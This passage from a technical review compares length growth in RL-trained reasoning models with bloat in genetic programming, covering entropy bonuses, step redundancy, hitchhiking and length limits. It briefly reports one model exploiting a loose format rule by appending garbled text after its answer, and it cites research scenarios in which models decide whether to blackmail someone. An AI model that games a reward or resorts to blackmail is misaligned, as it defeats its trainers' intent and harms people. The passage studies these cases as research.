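When two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more likely one increases its lead. In the example, the short answer's lead over the long ones grows from 2:1 to about 13:1 by the time accuracy reaches 95%. If one long answer had started with the full 10%, the lead would have grown only to about 7:1. Being numerous therefore hurts the long answers here, because their 10% is split into tiny shares.

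Sinha and colleagues describe the collapse onto a few outcomes as exponential. The collapse should be slower among equally rewarded answers, because their advantage shrinks as the wrong answers disappear. A language model also has no separate score for each answer. Long answers share wording and weights, so training on one can make the others more likely.

So with reward alone, length can drift in either direction. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) reports that in one experiment, responses quickly got shorter when the model was rewarded only for the right answer. Adding a reward for format kept them near their original length, and accuracy ended up about the same.

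### Entropy bonuses in practice

The entropy bonuses developers use differ from the one in the derivation. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) averages the entropy over a response's tokens, so a longer response does not earn a larger bonus. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) writes the standard bonus as a sum over tokens, but the gradient it gives only raises entropy at the tokens already sampled and gives no credit for reaching more uncertain tokens later.

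Including a sum over the output in the reward would encourage length directly. *ERR+* (2026), which rewards decreases in entropy during reasoning, scales down its total for this reason.

A token-by-token bonus can still lengthen responses by flattening the next-token distribution, which includes the option to stop. At the natural end of an answer, a model may give the end-of-text token a probability of 99%. Flattening lowers that probability a lot, while in the middle of a sentence it can raise a near-zero chance of stopping only slightly. If the distribution became uniform over 150,000 tokens, about 95% of responses would reach a cap of 8,192 tokens.

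Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and bonuses of different strengths. As expected, larger bonuses went with longer responses, which were more accurate on hard competition problems but less accurate on grade-school ones. With a coefficient of 0.1, length rose sharply and accuracy dropped suddenly on both kinds of problem. The gain on hard problems suggests that moderate bonuses helped the model find better reasoning, so not all of the extra length was waste.

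Strong entropy bonuses mostly add noise. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that they turned coherent solutions into largely meaningless sequences of tokens. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, explain why this gets worse with length. If the bonus moves a fraction ε of the probability at each step onto invalid tokens, and one invalid token ruins the reasoning, then the reasoning in a response of T tokens stays intact with probability (1 − ε)^T. When ε is 0.001, this probability is about 60% for 512 tokens and under 2% for 4,096.

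Their experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fit this account. Mild bonuses improved accuracy on competition mathematics when the cap was 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried reduced it at caps of 4,096 and above. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, the strongest bonus reduced accuracy from 64% to almost zero at a cap of 512. Real models often recover from a bad token, so the formula probably overestimates the damage from each one.

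If numbers were behind length growth in general, length should rise and fall with entropy. Across existing models the two do tend to go together, as *PEAR* (2025) found on four mathematics benchmarks. During training, however, they often come apart:

- Zhang and colleagues' adaptive method, which gives larger bonuses on harder questions, kept entropy higher than their baseline did but produced shorter responses.
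- Cheng and colleagues added extra credit for uncertain tokens to the advantage. Responses kept growing after step 1,000, when the baseline's had begun to shrink, yet entropy at step 2,000 was only 0.17, against 0.34 for the baseline.
- In *DeReason* (2026), a base model's entropy fell from about 2.0 to below 0.1. Responses to high-scoring questions kept their length or grew, while responses to low-scoring ones shrank from about 1,200 tokens to fewer than 500.
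- *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes models that collapsed into responses of about 8,100 tokens, close to the maximum, while entropy approached zero. The reward in those runs was itself based on token entropy. Adding a KL penalty turned the collapse into one towards short responses.

A near-deterministic model that writes until the cap can't be drifting towards the largest set of strings, because it barely spreads its probability across different strings. Zhang and colleagues also note that most recent training recipes with verifiable rewards omit the entropy bonus, the one addition that would make the number of possible strings decisive. The search-space explanation therefore seems a poor account of ordinary length growth in language models, although it describes how a badly tuned entropy bonus can fail.

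### Is an endless trace optimal?

Zhai and colleagues give a different argument for why a reward that ignores length should produce long traces. They use it to explain why so many of the final steps in their models' traces were unnecessary.

In their model, solving a problem takes K successful moves. At each step the policy can attempt a move, which succeeds with probability p, write something that makes no progress, or stop and answer. The reward is 1 if the policy has made at least K successful moves when it stops, and 0 otherwise. Their theorem is that no policy with a finite expected stopping time is optimal.

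The proof starts from any policy that stops in finite expected time and constructs a better one. Wherever the original would stop with fewer than K successes, the new policy keeps attempting moves until it has K, so it always succeeds. This adds at most K/p attempts on average, so the new policy is optimal and has a finite expected stopping time. This contradicts the theorem's claim that no such policy exists. For example, with K = 3 and p = 0.5, a policy that attempts moves until it has three successes always succeeds and needs six attempts on average.

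The error is in the argument that the original policy must sometimes fail. The proof treats the number of successes in M attempts as binomial, which is correct only if M doesn't depend on how the attempts turn out. M does depend on this if the policy stops as soon as it reaches K successes.

The conclusion does hold if the policy cannot tell which attempts have succeeded. It then has to choose M blindly, and the binomial formula applies. Once M is at least K − 1, one more attempt raises the probability of success by

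C(M, K − 1) × p^K × (1 − p)^(M − K + 1)

Here C(M, K − 1) is the number of ways to choose which K − 1 attempts succeeded. The gain is always positive but soon becomes tiny. With K = 3 and p = 0.5, the success rate is 94.5% after ten attempts, and an eleventh adds 2.2 percentage points. After 20 attempts it is 99.98%, and another adds less than 0.01 points.

No stopping point is best, because any policy that eventually answers would improve by making one more attempt first. In Zhai and colleagues' model, a policy that never stops counts as successful, but a real language model that never answered would receive no reward.

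In the repaired theorem, uncertainty about the answer is part of why outputs grow. A reward that ignores length doesn't penalize further work, but further work helps only while the answer may still be wrong. Once the answer is certain to be right, the model gets the same reward whether it stops immediately or writes another 1,000 tokens. The theorem can then explain why nothing discourages the extra tokens, but not why the model writes them.

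Some observations fit this account. Cheng and colleagues found that sentences containing words such as "verify" or "check" had higher average entropy than other sentences, so models seem to check their work more when they are uncertain. *ARES* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a trace cannot end while in an uncertain state, and derives a nearly linear relation between length and the number of high-entropy tokens. That result depends largely on the assumption that uncertain traces cannot end. Uncertainty about the next word also differs from uncertainty about the answer, since a model can give one answer a high probability and still have several likely ways to phrase it.

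A more direct test would be to tell a model reliably, during training, whether its current answer is right. If uncertainty is what makes traces long, they should become shorter even though the reward still ignores length. Zhai and colleagues argue that any remedy must make the reward depend on length, but their theorem does not prove this for cases where a model can tell that its answer is right.

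The theorem also assumes that further reasoning never undoes progress. Suppose instead that each extra step has a 10% chance of correcting a wrong answer and a 2% chance of spoiling a right one. Accuracy then approaches 10/12, or about 83%, whatever its starting value. A model that is right 60% of the time on a question becomes more accurate by continuing, while one that is right 95% of the time should answer at once, even if it can't tell whether its answer is right.

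## Are redundant reasoning steps like introns, and do they protect anything?

The search-space explanation is that programs grow simply because long programs outnumber short ones of equal fitness. Under the protection explanation, the extra length is useful because inactive code shields a program's working parts from crossover. If reasoning steps that look useless do something similar for a language model, removing them could do more harm than expected.

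### How padding protects an evolved program

*Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2019) traces the theory to the programmer Andrew Singleton, whom Tackett credited with it in 1994. Suppose two programs have the same fitness and the same 20 working nodes, but one has 40 nodes in total and the other has 200. A random cut hits working code half the time in the first program and a tenth of the time in the second. If crossover produces 90% of the children and every such hit ruins the child, 55% of the first program's children work as well as their parent, compared with 91% of the second's. If both lines start with equal numbers and children inherit their parents' padding, the second program's line will outnumber the first's by about 12 to 1 after five generations.

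The padded program scores no better than its rival, so its advantage appears only in its descendants. The theory therefore applies only if the operator does damage at random and descendants inherit the padding. The number of cuts per child must also stay the same as programs grow. Otherwise, padding would increase the total number of cuts without reducing the number that hit the working code.

Soule and Heckendorn's result with single-node mutations supports this account. In a doctoral thesis, Soule tested the theory on three problems from different fields and concluded that protection causes growth but cannot explain all of it. Removal bias produced enough growth to account for the rest.

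Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, point out that code that makes a program harder to damage also makes it harder to improve. But it need not stop improvement. Langdon and Banzhaf evolved formulas to fit a curve in ten runs with 4,000 trees each, and the largest trees reached 13 to 15 million nodes. Improvements became rarer, but each run still had between 389 and 3,583 generations in which fitness improved.

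Inactive code in a program is fairly easy to find. Banzhaf and Bakurov calculate the output of every branch on every training case, then replace large branches with the smallest ones that give the same outputs. This method would reduce the nine-node program from the start of the report to the branch x × x.

A reasoning trace has no separate output for each step, and a model can use everything it has written so far to choose the next token. To find out whether a step matters, researchers have to remove or change some of the text and see what happens to the answer.

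### Cutting the trace short

Zhai and colleagues collected 1,880 traces with correct final answers from four reasoning models on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. They divided each trace into steps at paragraph breaks and at sentences that began with words such as "So" or "Wait". For each trace, they gave the model that produced it only the first step, then the first two, and so on, each time forcing it to stop thinking and answer. A trace's redundancy is 1 − k/N, where N is its total number of steps and k is the number of steps given when the model first answered correctly.

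Average redundancy ranged from 61.3% to 92.5% across the eight combinations of model and benchmark. The table gives the MATH-500 results. It also includes a repeat of the test, in which GPT-4o-mini, a model from a different developer, read the shortened traces and answered.

| Model | Mean steps per trace | Redundancy, same model answering | Redundancy, GPT-4o-mini answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.3 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
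| QwQ-32B | 46.1 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 32.4 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 61.6 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

In six of the eight combinations, the first step alone was enough in at least half of the traces. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps about where log x² is defined, though the first step was enough to answer the question. On another, it needed all 45 of its steps to convert a number between bases.

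These figures don't show that the first step was needed, because Zhai and colleagues did not test an empty trace. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything will appear to need one step, and a 20-step trace will then score 95% whatever it contains. Greenblatt found in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) that Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems with no reasoning trace.

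If DeepSeek-R1 could do the same for 45% of its correct MATH-500 traces, and each of those had a redundancy of 95%, the remaining traces would average about 48%, well below the reported overall average of 69%.

The GPT-4o-mini results give this concern some support. Qwen3-Thinking's redundancy falls from 91% to 31% when GPT-4o-mini answers from the same shortened traces. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-Thinking is especially good at reading its own style of reasoning. It may also just be better at solving the problems unaided.

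Lucky guesses could also inflate the redundancy measure, since it uses the first right answer even if the model would get it wrong after the next step. If each of ten early cuts had an independent 10% chance of producing a lucky right answer, the chance of at least one would be 65%.

### Deleting a step

Zhai and colleagues also deleted steps one at a time. This changed the answer for 80 of 8,507 steps (0.9%) on MATH-500 and 125 of 3,042 (4.1%) on GSM8K. Of the 80 steps on MATH-500, 62 were in DeepSeek-R1's traces. In the other three models' traces on that benchmark, deletion changed the answer for only about one step in 430.

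These numbers are low partly because deleting a step leaves the later steps unchanged. The model wrote those steps with the deleted step in view, and they usually contain the answer, so the model can usually copy it from the end whichever earlier step is missing. In a separate test on correct MATH-500 traces, the last 5% of the trace was always enough to recover QwQ-32B's answer, and at least 96% of the time it was enough for DeepSeek-R1.

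Deleting steps one at a time also misses steps that back each other up. If a model works out a value in step 5 and again in step 9, deleting either step alone changes nothing, so the test counts both as redundant, even though deleting both might make the answer wrong.

Deleting a branch from a program is a fairer test, because the computer then recalculates everything that depends on that branch. The closest equivalent for a trace is to let the model rewrite everything after the deleted step. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, where the model wrote a replacement. They then compared the final answers, counting only the replacements that differed in meaning from the original sentence.

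Forcing an answer after each sentence instead made calculations appear to matter most. With resampling, the most important sentences were those that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work. This is probably because a plan largely determines which calculations follow, so a model that loses a calculation will often redo it. The study used only 20 traces, on ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so it can't establish how many steps are redundant in general. But it shows that forced answers can miss a step whose effect comes through later text.

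In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that models often bring back deleted content later in the trace, so the researchers kept resampling until it stayed out. In scenarios where a model decides whether to blackmail someone, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important when a sentence was removed only once. Planning sentences stood out only when their content was absent from the whole trace. But a sentence that keeps returning isn't necessarily useful, because a verbal habit would return too.

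### Decorative steps

Another approach is to change a step slightly and see whether the model's answer shifts. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, make small random changes to the numbers in a step, in the steps before it, or in both. They then force the model to answer straight after the step. Let P(c, s) be the probability that it gives its original final answer, where c is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are altered, and s does the same for the step itself. The step's score is

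score = ½ × ( |P(1, 1) − P(1, 0)| + |P(0, 1) − P(0, 0)| )

The first difference measures whether the step is necessary when the earlier steps are sound, and the second measures whether it can lead the model to the answer when they are wrong. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of giving its original answer if a check is intact and a 94% chance if the check is altered. When the earlier steps are altered, those chances fall to 70% and 20%. The check scores 0.255, the average of the two differences (0.01 and 0.50). Almost all of that score comes from the second difference, but a test that only deletes the check would probably count it as redundant.

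Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has almost no causal effect. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. When they removed the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps, the model kept most of its accuracy. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered its accuracy, so the score identifies steps the model uses.

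Even so, some low-scoring steps may be useful. An early plan can score close to zero because the model cannot yet answer the question, with or without the plan. Changing the numbers also leaves the step's tokens in place, so the score would miss any benefit that comes just from having more tokens.

### Meaningless text that helps

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can use the internal results of earlier ones. Extra tokens could therefore help even if their text means nothing. Researchers test this by replacing the model's written reasoning between question and answer with filler, such as a row of dots.

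*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau et al., 2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. Small networks could learn to use filler, but only with training designed for the purpose. More recent models can benefit without special training. In Greenblatt's experiment, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains on systems of equations. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler also helped when a model wrote its own. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, improved from 29% to 46% when it counted for 25 tokens before answering.

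Brauer and colleagues tested whether the filler dots held any of the model's intermediate work by copying DeepSeek V3's internal states at the dots from one problem into its run on a matched problem with a different intermediate value. The answer changed in 35% of pairs, and in 6% the model gave the first problem's answer. The dots were the same in both runs, so the difference must have come from the internal states.

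Filler tokens don't always help. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that their effect on smaller open models depended on the type and number of tokens, and that more than 64 padding tokens severely harmed most of the models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda found that gains varied by task and token type, and that extra computation did not explain all of the gains. Reinforcement learning led one model to favor some fillers over others but brought no lasting benefit.

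Useful filler is unlike an intron, because what the model computes while processing the filler affects its answer. But these experiments don't show that idle sentences in an ordinary trace work the same way, since a model that can write out its working may gain nothing from adding dots.

A reasoning step may help by adding computation even when its content is unneeded, and this possibility affects some redundancy tests more than others. If a model answers correctly after the first step of a trace, it needed neither the information nor the computation in the rest. Deleting one idle step out of fifty is less informative, because it removes only about a fiftieth of the extra computation.

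### Protection from sampling errors

Crossover damages programs between generations, after the parents have been scored. Random sampling can disrupt a language model's output earlier, while the model is still writing it, because one badly sampled token can spoil the reasoning that follows.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 problems right on its first pass, and a final check corrects 7 of the 10 mistakes. The check raises accuracy from 90% to 97%, so training with a verifiable reward favours it directly. But in 90 of the 97 right answers, the check corrected nothing. Someone who looked only at right answers would find nearly all the checks redundant, even though dropping the check altogether would lower accuracy by seven points. Zhai and colleagues' sample has this limitation because they kept only the traces that ended in a right answer.

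Checks like these make the response that contains them more likely to earn a reward, so ordinary selection is enough to explain why they become more common. They are not introns, which do nothing for the program that contains them.

Idle text gives no such protection. Crossover typically makes one cut per child, so padding can make the cut less likely to land in working code, but a sampling error can occur at every token. If a solution depends on 200 tokens and each has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, the solution fails about 18% of the time, whether the model writes 50 idle tokens around it or 5,000. Idle tokens could even raise the failure rate, since an error in one of them might cause errors in the solution.

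Experiments with corrupted traces suggest that self-checks protect the answer only some of the time. Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers before a self-check but left the check itself correct. Sometimes the model followed the check and recovered the right answer, and sometimes it ignored the check and gave a wrong one. They could sometimes make a model use a check it had ignored by shifting its internal states towards those typical of high-scoring steps.

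Models may also handle artificial errors differently from their own. In one of the blackmail scenarios, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences had no effect on the nearby text 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had produced itself in that context. If models ignore unfamiliar insertions more readily, tests with artificial errors will make their reasoning look more robust than it is.

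A better test might be to train copies of the same model at different sampling temperatures, which control how randomly the model picks each token. If checking defends against sampling errors, the copies trained at higher temperatures should learn to check more.

### Protection from harmful updates

Padding might also protect a policy from harmful gradient updates, which are the closest counterpart to crossover, but there seems to be no experiment showing that it does.

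Per-response normalisation allows limited protection in theory, because it divides each token's contribution to the update by the response's length. If a wrongly penalised response has 20 important tokens out of 200, padding it to 2,000 tokens reduces the penalty on each important token to a tenth. Inactive code in genetic programming similarly makes cuts less likely to land in working code.

But this protection disappears if the loss uses a constant divisor. Even when present, it weakens helpful updates as much as harmful ones, and it does not protect against updates from other responses, which change the same weights. Even if a verbose policy did withstand updates better, training normally has only one policy, so there would be no concise policy for it to displace.

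Researchers could still test whether verbose policies are more robust. They could take a verbose and a concise version of a model with equal accuracy, add the same amount of random noise to the weights of each, and compare how much accuracy each loses. If the verbose version lost less, they would need to repeat the test with the useful checks removed from its reasoning to see whether the redundant text had helped.

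### Hitchhiking

Useless code can also spread without protecting anything, simply because it sits next to useful code. Researchers first noticed this effect, called hitchhiking, in genetic algorithms that evolve bit strings. According to Banzhaf and Bakurov, Tackett showed that selection and recombination together also cause it in genetic programming.

GRPO creates a similar opportunity by giving every token in a response the same credit. But it rewards a redundant step when the answer is right and penalizes it when the answer is wrong, so uniform credit alone does not make such steps more common.

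In the earlier group of 16 rollouts, the 4 right answers each had an advantage of +1.73 and the 12 wrong ones each had −0.58. If an idle remark appears in 2 right answers and 6 wrong ones, its advantages sum to roughly zero. If it appears in 3 right and 5 wrong, they sum to about +2.3, and training makes the remark more likely. Such luck should mostly average out over many groups, so lasting growth requires the remark to keep appearing alongside something useful.

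Suppose half of a model's responses include a check that raises accuracy from 30% to 50%. The model also restates the question in 80% of the responses with a check, but in only 20% of those without. Restating has no effect on accuracy, yet responses that include it are right 46% of the time, compared with 34% for the rest. Training will therefore reinforce both habits. Once every response includes the check, restating is no longer correlated with accuracy, so training stops reinforcing it. But if the reward doesn't depend on length, training doesn't discourage restating either.

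Wu and colleagues' word counts on solved questions are consistent with this, but the counts don't separate useful reconsideration from the idle remarks that came with it. Zhao and colleagues suggest using their score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which would test this more directly. If idle steps stopped spreading when each step received credit for its own effect, uniform credit would be the likely cause of their spread.

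### Text after the answer

Idle text can influence the answer only if it comes before it, because the model generates the answer from the text that precedes it. Tang and colleagues saw idle text grow after the answer while testing format rules on their 104-billion-parameter model. Under a rule that required only a pair of tags around the reasoning, responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The researchers read the responses and found that the model kept adding garbled text after its answer and never stopped properly.

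The garbled text after the answer is the closest case to dead code in a language model's output. It fits Silva's definition of inviable code, since no change to it could make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. It also received part of the credit for right answers. If a right answer ends after 1,000 tokens and 3,000 garbled tokens follow, a token-level loss puts three quarters of the response's positive weight on the garbled part.

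Tang and colleagues say the model exploited the loose format, but a longer tail earned no extra reward. The rule explains why training did not discourage the tail, but not why it grew. The tail may have grown by hitchhiking, if right answers happened to have longer tails than wrong ones, but the researchers don't report those lengths.

A stricter rule stopped the runaway growth. It required separate tags around the reasoning and the answer, followed immediately by the end-of-text token. Only responses that ended properly received any credit, so the model lost its reward when it produced the garbled text.

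## What happens when length is capped?

Tang and colleagues' stricter format rule gives no reward to a response that hits the token limit, because the response never ends properly. A token limit can therefore discourage long responses even when the reward has no length term. Genetic programmers also limit program size, and have found that the results depend heavily on how the system handles a program that exceeds the limit.

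### Limits on evolved programs

A limit can apply to a program's size, counted in nodes, or to its depth, counted in levels below the root. Poli and colleagues call such limits the first and simplest way to control growth. Many systems check the child after crossover or mutation and, if it exceeds the limit, put a copy of one of its parents into the population instead.

When a genetic programming system replaces each oversized child with an exact copy of its parent, programs stay under the limit, but the population fills with programs just below it. Parents near the limit have oversized children more often, so they are copied more often. Suppose crossover ruins 40% of children of any size, and half the children of a parent near the limit are too big, while a small parent's children never are. Then 60% of the small parent's offspring are undamaged, compared with 80% of the larger parent's,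 because half of the larger parent's offspring are copies that avoid the damage from crossover.

| Treatment of an oversized child | Working offspring of a small parent | Working offspring of a parent near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the parent instead | 60% | 80% |
| Keep the child but give it a fitness of 0 | 60% | 30% |
| Try again with the same parents | 60% | 60% |

In the first row, half of the near-limit parent's offspring are exact copies, so crossover cannot have damaged them. According to the protection theory, inactive code gives long programs this kind of advantage, but here the limit provides it. The other two rows show the repairs that Poli and colleagues describe. One repair gives the oversized child a fitness of 0, so selection removes it in the next round. The other tries again, either with new crossover points in the same parents or with new parents.

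Limits also affect the shape of programs. A binary tree ten levels deep can have from 21 to 2,047 nodes, so a program that has reached a depth limit can keep growing by adding nodes to its shallower branches. Poli and colleagues report that depth limits produce bushy trees and size limits produce stringy ones. By Langdon's formula for random trees, a typical tree of 2,047 nodes is about 113 levels deep.

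*The Effects of Size and Depth Limits on Tree Based Genetic Programming* (Crane and McPhee, 2005) found that size limits and depth limits control average tree size in much the same way. Size limits controlled it more finely and reliably, and affected the trees' shapes less. This is consistent with the stringy trees if most trees of a given size are stringy anyway.

A size limit doesn't always determine the average program size. *On the Strength of Size Limits in Linear Genetic Programming* (McPhee, Jarvis and Crane, 2004) studies programs stored as sequences instead of trees. It calls a limit strong if the population's average size settles at a fairly stable value, and weak if it does not.

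A limit that is too tight can rule out every solution. Poli and colleagues suggest estimating the size of the smallest possible solution and adding a margin of, say, 50% to 200%. They admit that good limits can be hard to guess.

### What happens to a truncated rollout

On a mathematics problem, a rollout truncated at the token limit usually has no final answer, so the checker marks it wrong. This matches the first repair, which gives an oversized program a fitness of 0. Training never replaces a failed response with a copy of an old one, so rollouts shouldn't cluster just below the limit the way programs do.

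Suppose four responses to a question would all reach the right answer, after 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. With a generous limit, all four earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the longest response is cut off before it reaches the answer and earns 0. Its advantage is −1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of +0.58. With these advantages as the weights in the covariance model, the covariance of length and weight is −866, so responses get shorter.

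Developers can instead mask truncated responses by leaving their tokens out of the loss. This is closer to the second repair, because a truncated response then counts neither for nor against the policy. In the example, masking removes all the pressure if the system drops the truncated response before it calculates the advantages. If it calculates them first, the finished responses still get credit for scoring higher than the truncated one, and a quarter of the pressure remains.

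### Filtering and soft punishment

Yu and colleagues introduced two rules for overlong responses in *DAPO* (2025). They were worried mainly about noise in the reward, since a sound line of reasoning can lose its reward just because it is long. Overlong filtering masks truncated responses. Soft overlong punishment adds a graded penalty to the reward for correctness:

R_length(y) = 0, if |y| ≤ L_max − L_cache

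R_length(y) = ((L_max − L_cache) − |y|) / L_cache, if L_max − L_cache < |y| ≤ L_max

R_length(y) = −1, if |y| > L_max

Here |y| is the response's length, L_max is the limit and L_cache is the width of the zone in which the penalty grows. Yu and colleagues used a limit of 20,480 tokens and a zone of 4,096, so the penalty begins at 16,384 tokens. Before the penalty, right answers score +1 and wrong ones −1. A right answer of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 0.5. One that ends exactly at the limit scores 0, which is better than a short wrong answer.

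The DAPO experiments added techniques to GRPO one at a time and trained Qwen2.5-32B with each combination. Filtering raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%. Another change brought it to 38%, and soft punishment then raised it to 41%. A different order might have given different gains.

The two rules should have opposite effects on length, and *VL Norm* found this when it tested them separately on the Countdown puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model. Filtering gave the longest responses and soft punishment the shortest. Neither rule was effective in that setting, and *VL Norm* suggests that soft punishment limited the model's exploration too much.

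Whether filtering helps may depend on the limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes training in stages with increasing limits. Filtering improved results in the first stage, when the limit was 8K tokens. In the last stage, at 32K, training without filtering gave better results and more concise responses. This is probably because many responses cut off at 8K would have reached a right answer, while those still unfinished at 32K are less likely to.

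*ReSPO* (2026) uses a similar penalty over a much wider range than DAPO. The penalty starts at 4,096 tokens and reaches −1 at the limit of 8,192, so it covers the upper half of the permitted range, compared with the last fifth in DAPO. Because it starts so far below the limit, it is as much a length penalty as a way to soften the limit.

### A wider window

Tang and colleagues trained their 104-billion-parameter model with two response windows, 16K and 32K tokens. The wider window made responses nearly twice as long on average but increased the reward only marginally. They conclude that the model fills the available window whether a problem is easy or hard.

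The averages may also have differed because the 16K window held length down, while the wider one allowed growth that had other causes. The 16K window cuts off more responses, and each of those loses its reward under the strict format rule. Under either explanation, most of the extra length looks like bloat, though the comparison uses reward during training instead of accuracy on new problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had gained more from a higher limit, since its performance jumped when DeepSeek doubled it.

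In the last phase of training their trillion-parameter model, Tang and colleagues sorted questions into three difficulty levels, each with its own length limit and system prompt. Users can choose a mode through the system prompt. The table includes results on the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Mode | Limit in training | Mean tokens in testing | 2026 AIME | February 2026 HMMT |
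|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4K | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 16K | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 64K | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

The high mode uses over 12,000 more tokens per response than the medium mode and scores 0.6 points higher on the AIME and 4.3 points higher on the harder HMMT. Responses in the low and medium modes use only about half of their training limits on average, so they do not cluster near the limit as evolved programs do when the system replaces oversized offspring with their parents.

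### Training in a short context

If a limit can shorten responses, it may cause some of the shortening that researchers attribute to length penalties. Many of them train with both a penalty and a limit of about 4K tokens, far below the limit used to train the starting model.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, tested this with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a reasoning model whose developers had trained it with limits rising from 8K to 24K. They trained it further with plain GRPO, a limit of 4K and a reward only for correctness. They compared it with three methods for shortening reasoning, also with a 4K limit:

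- ThinkPrune gives no reward to responses that exceed a token limit, and tightens the limit in rounds.
- LAPO steers the model towards the lengths of its own successful solutions.
- L1-Max trains the model to respect a stated maximum length.

The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Further training | Mean tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,118 | 52.4% |
| Plain GRPO | 3,775 | 53.6% |
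| ThinkPrune | 4,004 | 53.4% |
| LAPO | 4,127 | 53.3% |
| L1-Max | 1,828 | 48.0% |

Plain GRPO shortened responses by 26%, more than ThinkPrune or LAPO did. Comparing a penalised model only with the starting model may therefore overstate how much the penalty shortened responses. Compared with plain GRPO, LAPO's length control did not visibly shorten responses here, while L1-Max's clearly did but also reduced accuracy.

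The similarity to ThinkPrune is less surprising, because ThinkPrune itself imposes a hard limit on length. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) classifies truncation as a special case of a length reward that gives the normal reward up to a target length and nothing beyond it. It lists ThinkPrune's successive limits as 4,096, 3,072 and 2,048 tokens. *ThinkPrune* (2025) reports that the method halved the reasoning length of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the 2024 AIME with a 2% drop in performance.

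Wang, Yu and colleagues did not vary the limit, so they can't say how much of the 26% reduction came from truncation. Some of it may have come from further training of any kind, since plain GRPO also shortened Qwen3-8B's responses in the experiments on Implicit Compression Regularization. They also used only one starting model, but neither problem changes the conclusion that a length penalty was unnecessary.

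Under the short limit, accuracy fluctuated and then declined as training continued, and the policy's entropy fell quickly. On three tests of general reasoning, the model trained with plain GRPO used 43% fewer tokens than the starting model and was about one point less accurate. The researchers suspect that truncation penalises good reasoning. When they took correct responses of up to 8K tokens from the starting model and cut them at 4K, about 29% failed the check, and most of those had lost only the boxed answer or the closing steps.

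The proposed remedy, Step-level Advantage Selection, splits each response into steps and measures the model's confidence in each step from its token probabilities. It sets the advantage to zero for the least confident 30% of steps in correct responses and the most confident 30% in failed ones, so those steps receive neither credit nor blame. Responses averaged 3,407 tokens, accuracy was 54.5%, and entropy stayed higher. When the method was applied only to correct responses, accuracy was 53.9% and length hardly changed. This suggests that not penalizing good steps in failed responses helped, though the difference is small.

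*DLER* (2025) also keeps a hard length limit but changes the training algorithm. It normalises rewards over the whole batch, raises the upper clipping threshold and leaves out questions that lack a balanced training signal. The paper reports that the full recipe recovers all of the accuracy lost with batch-wise normalisation alone. Wu and colleagues later tested the released 7-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME, where it used a quarter as many tokens as the starting model but scored 50.6%, down from 55.1%. On the easier MATH-500, accuracy was essentially unchanged.

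### Cutting only the outliers

A fixed limit applies to every question, however hard. Wu and colleagues wanted to stop the growth on questions the model already solves without restricting it on others. Their method, Dynamic Outlier Truncation (DOT), acts only when every rollout in a group is right. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of the group's lengths and sets a cutoff:

T = mean + 3 × standard deviation

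If a response exceeds the cutoff by at least 32 tokens, DOT cuts it there and checks the shortened text again. A response whose answer was cut off now scores 0, and GRPO updates the policy as usual.

Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question and cut off any that ran more than three standard deviations above the mean length. If all 32 are correct, and 31 take 1,000 tokens while one takes 5,000, the cutoff is 3,212 tokens. The long response loses its last 1,788 tokens. If its answer was in those tokens, it also loses its reward, and its advantage is −5.57, while each of the others has +0.18. Without the cut, all the advantages would have been zero. The rule needs large groups, because in a group of ten or fewer no response can be more than three standard deviations above the mean.

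The DOT experiments used three sizes of DeepSeek's distilled models, each trained with an overall length limit of either 4K or 8K tokens. These are the results on the 2024 AIME.

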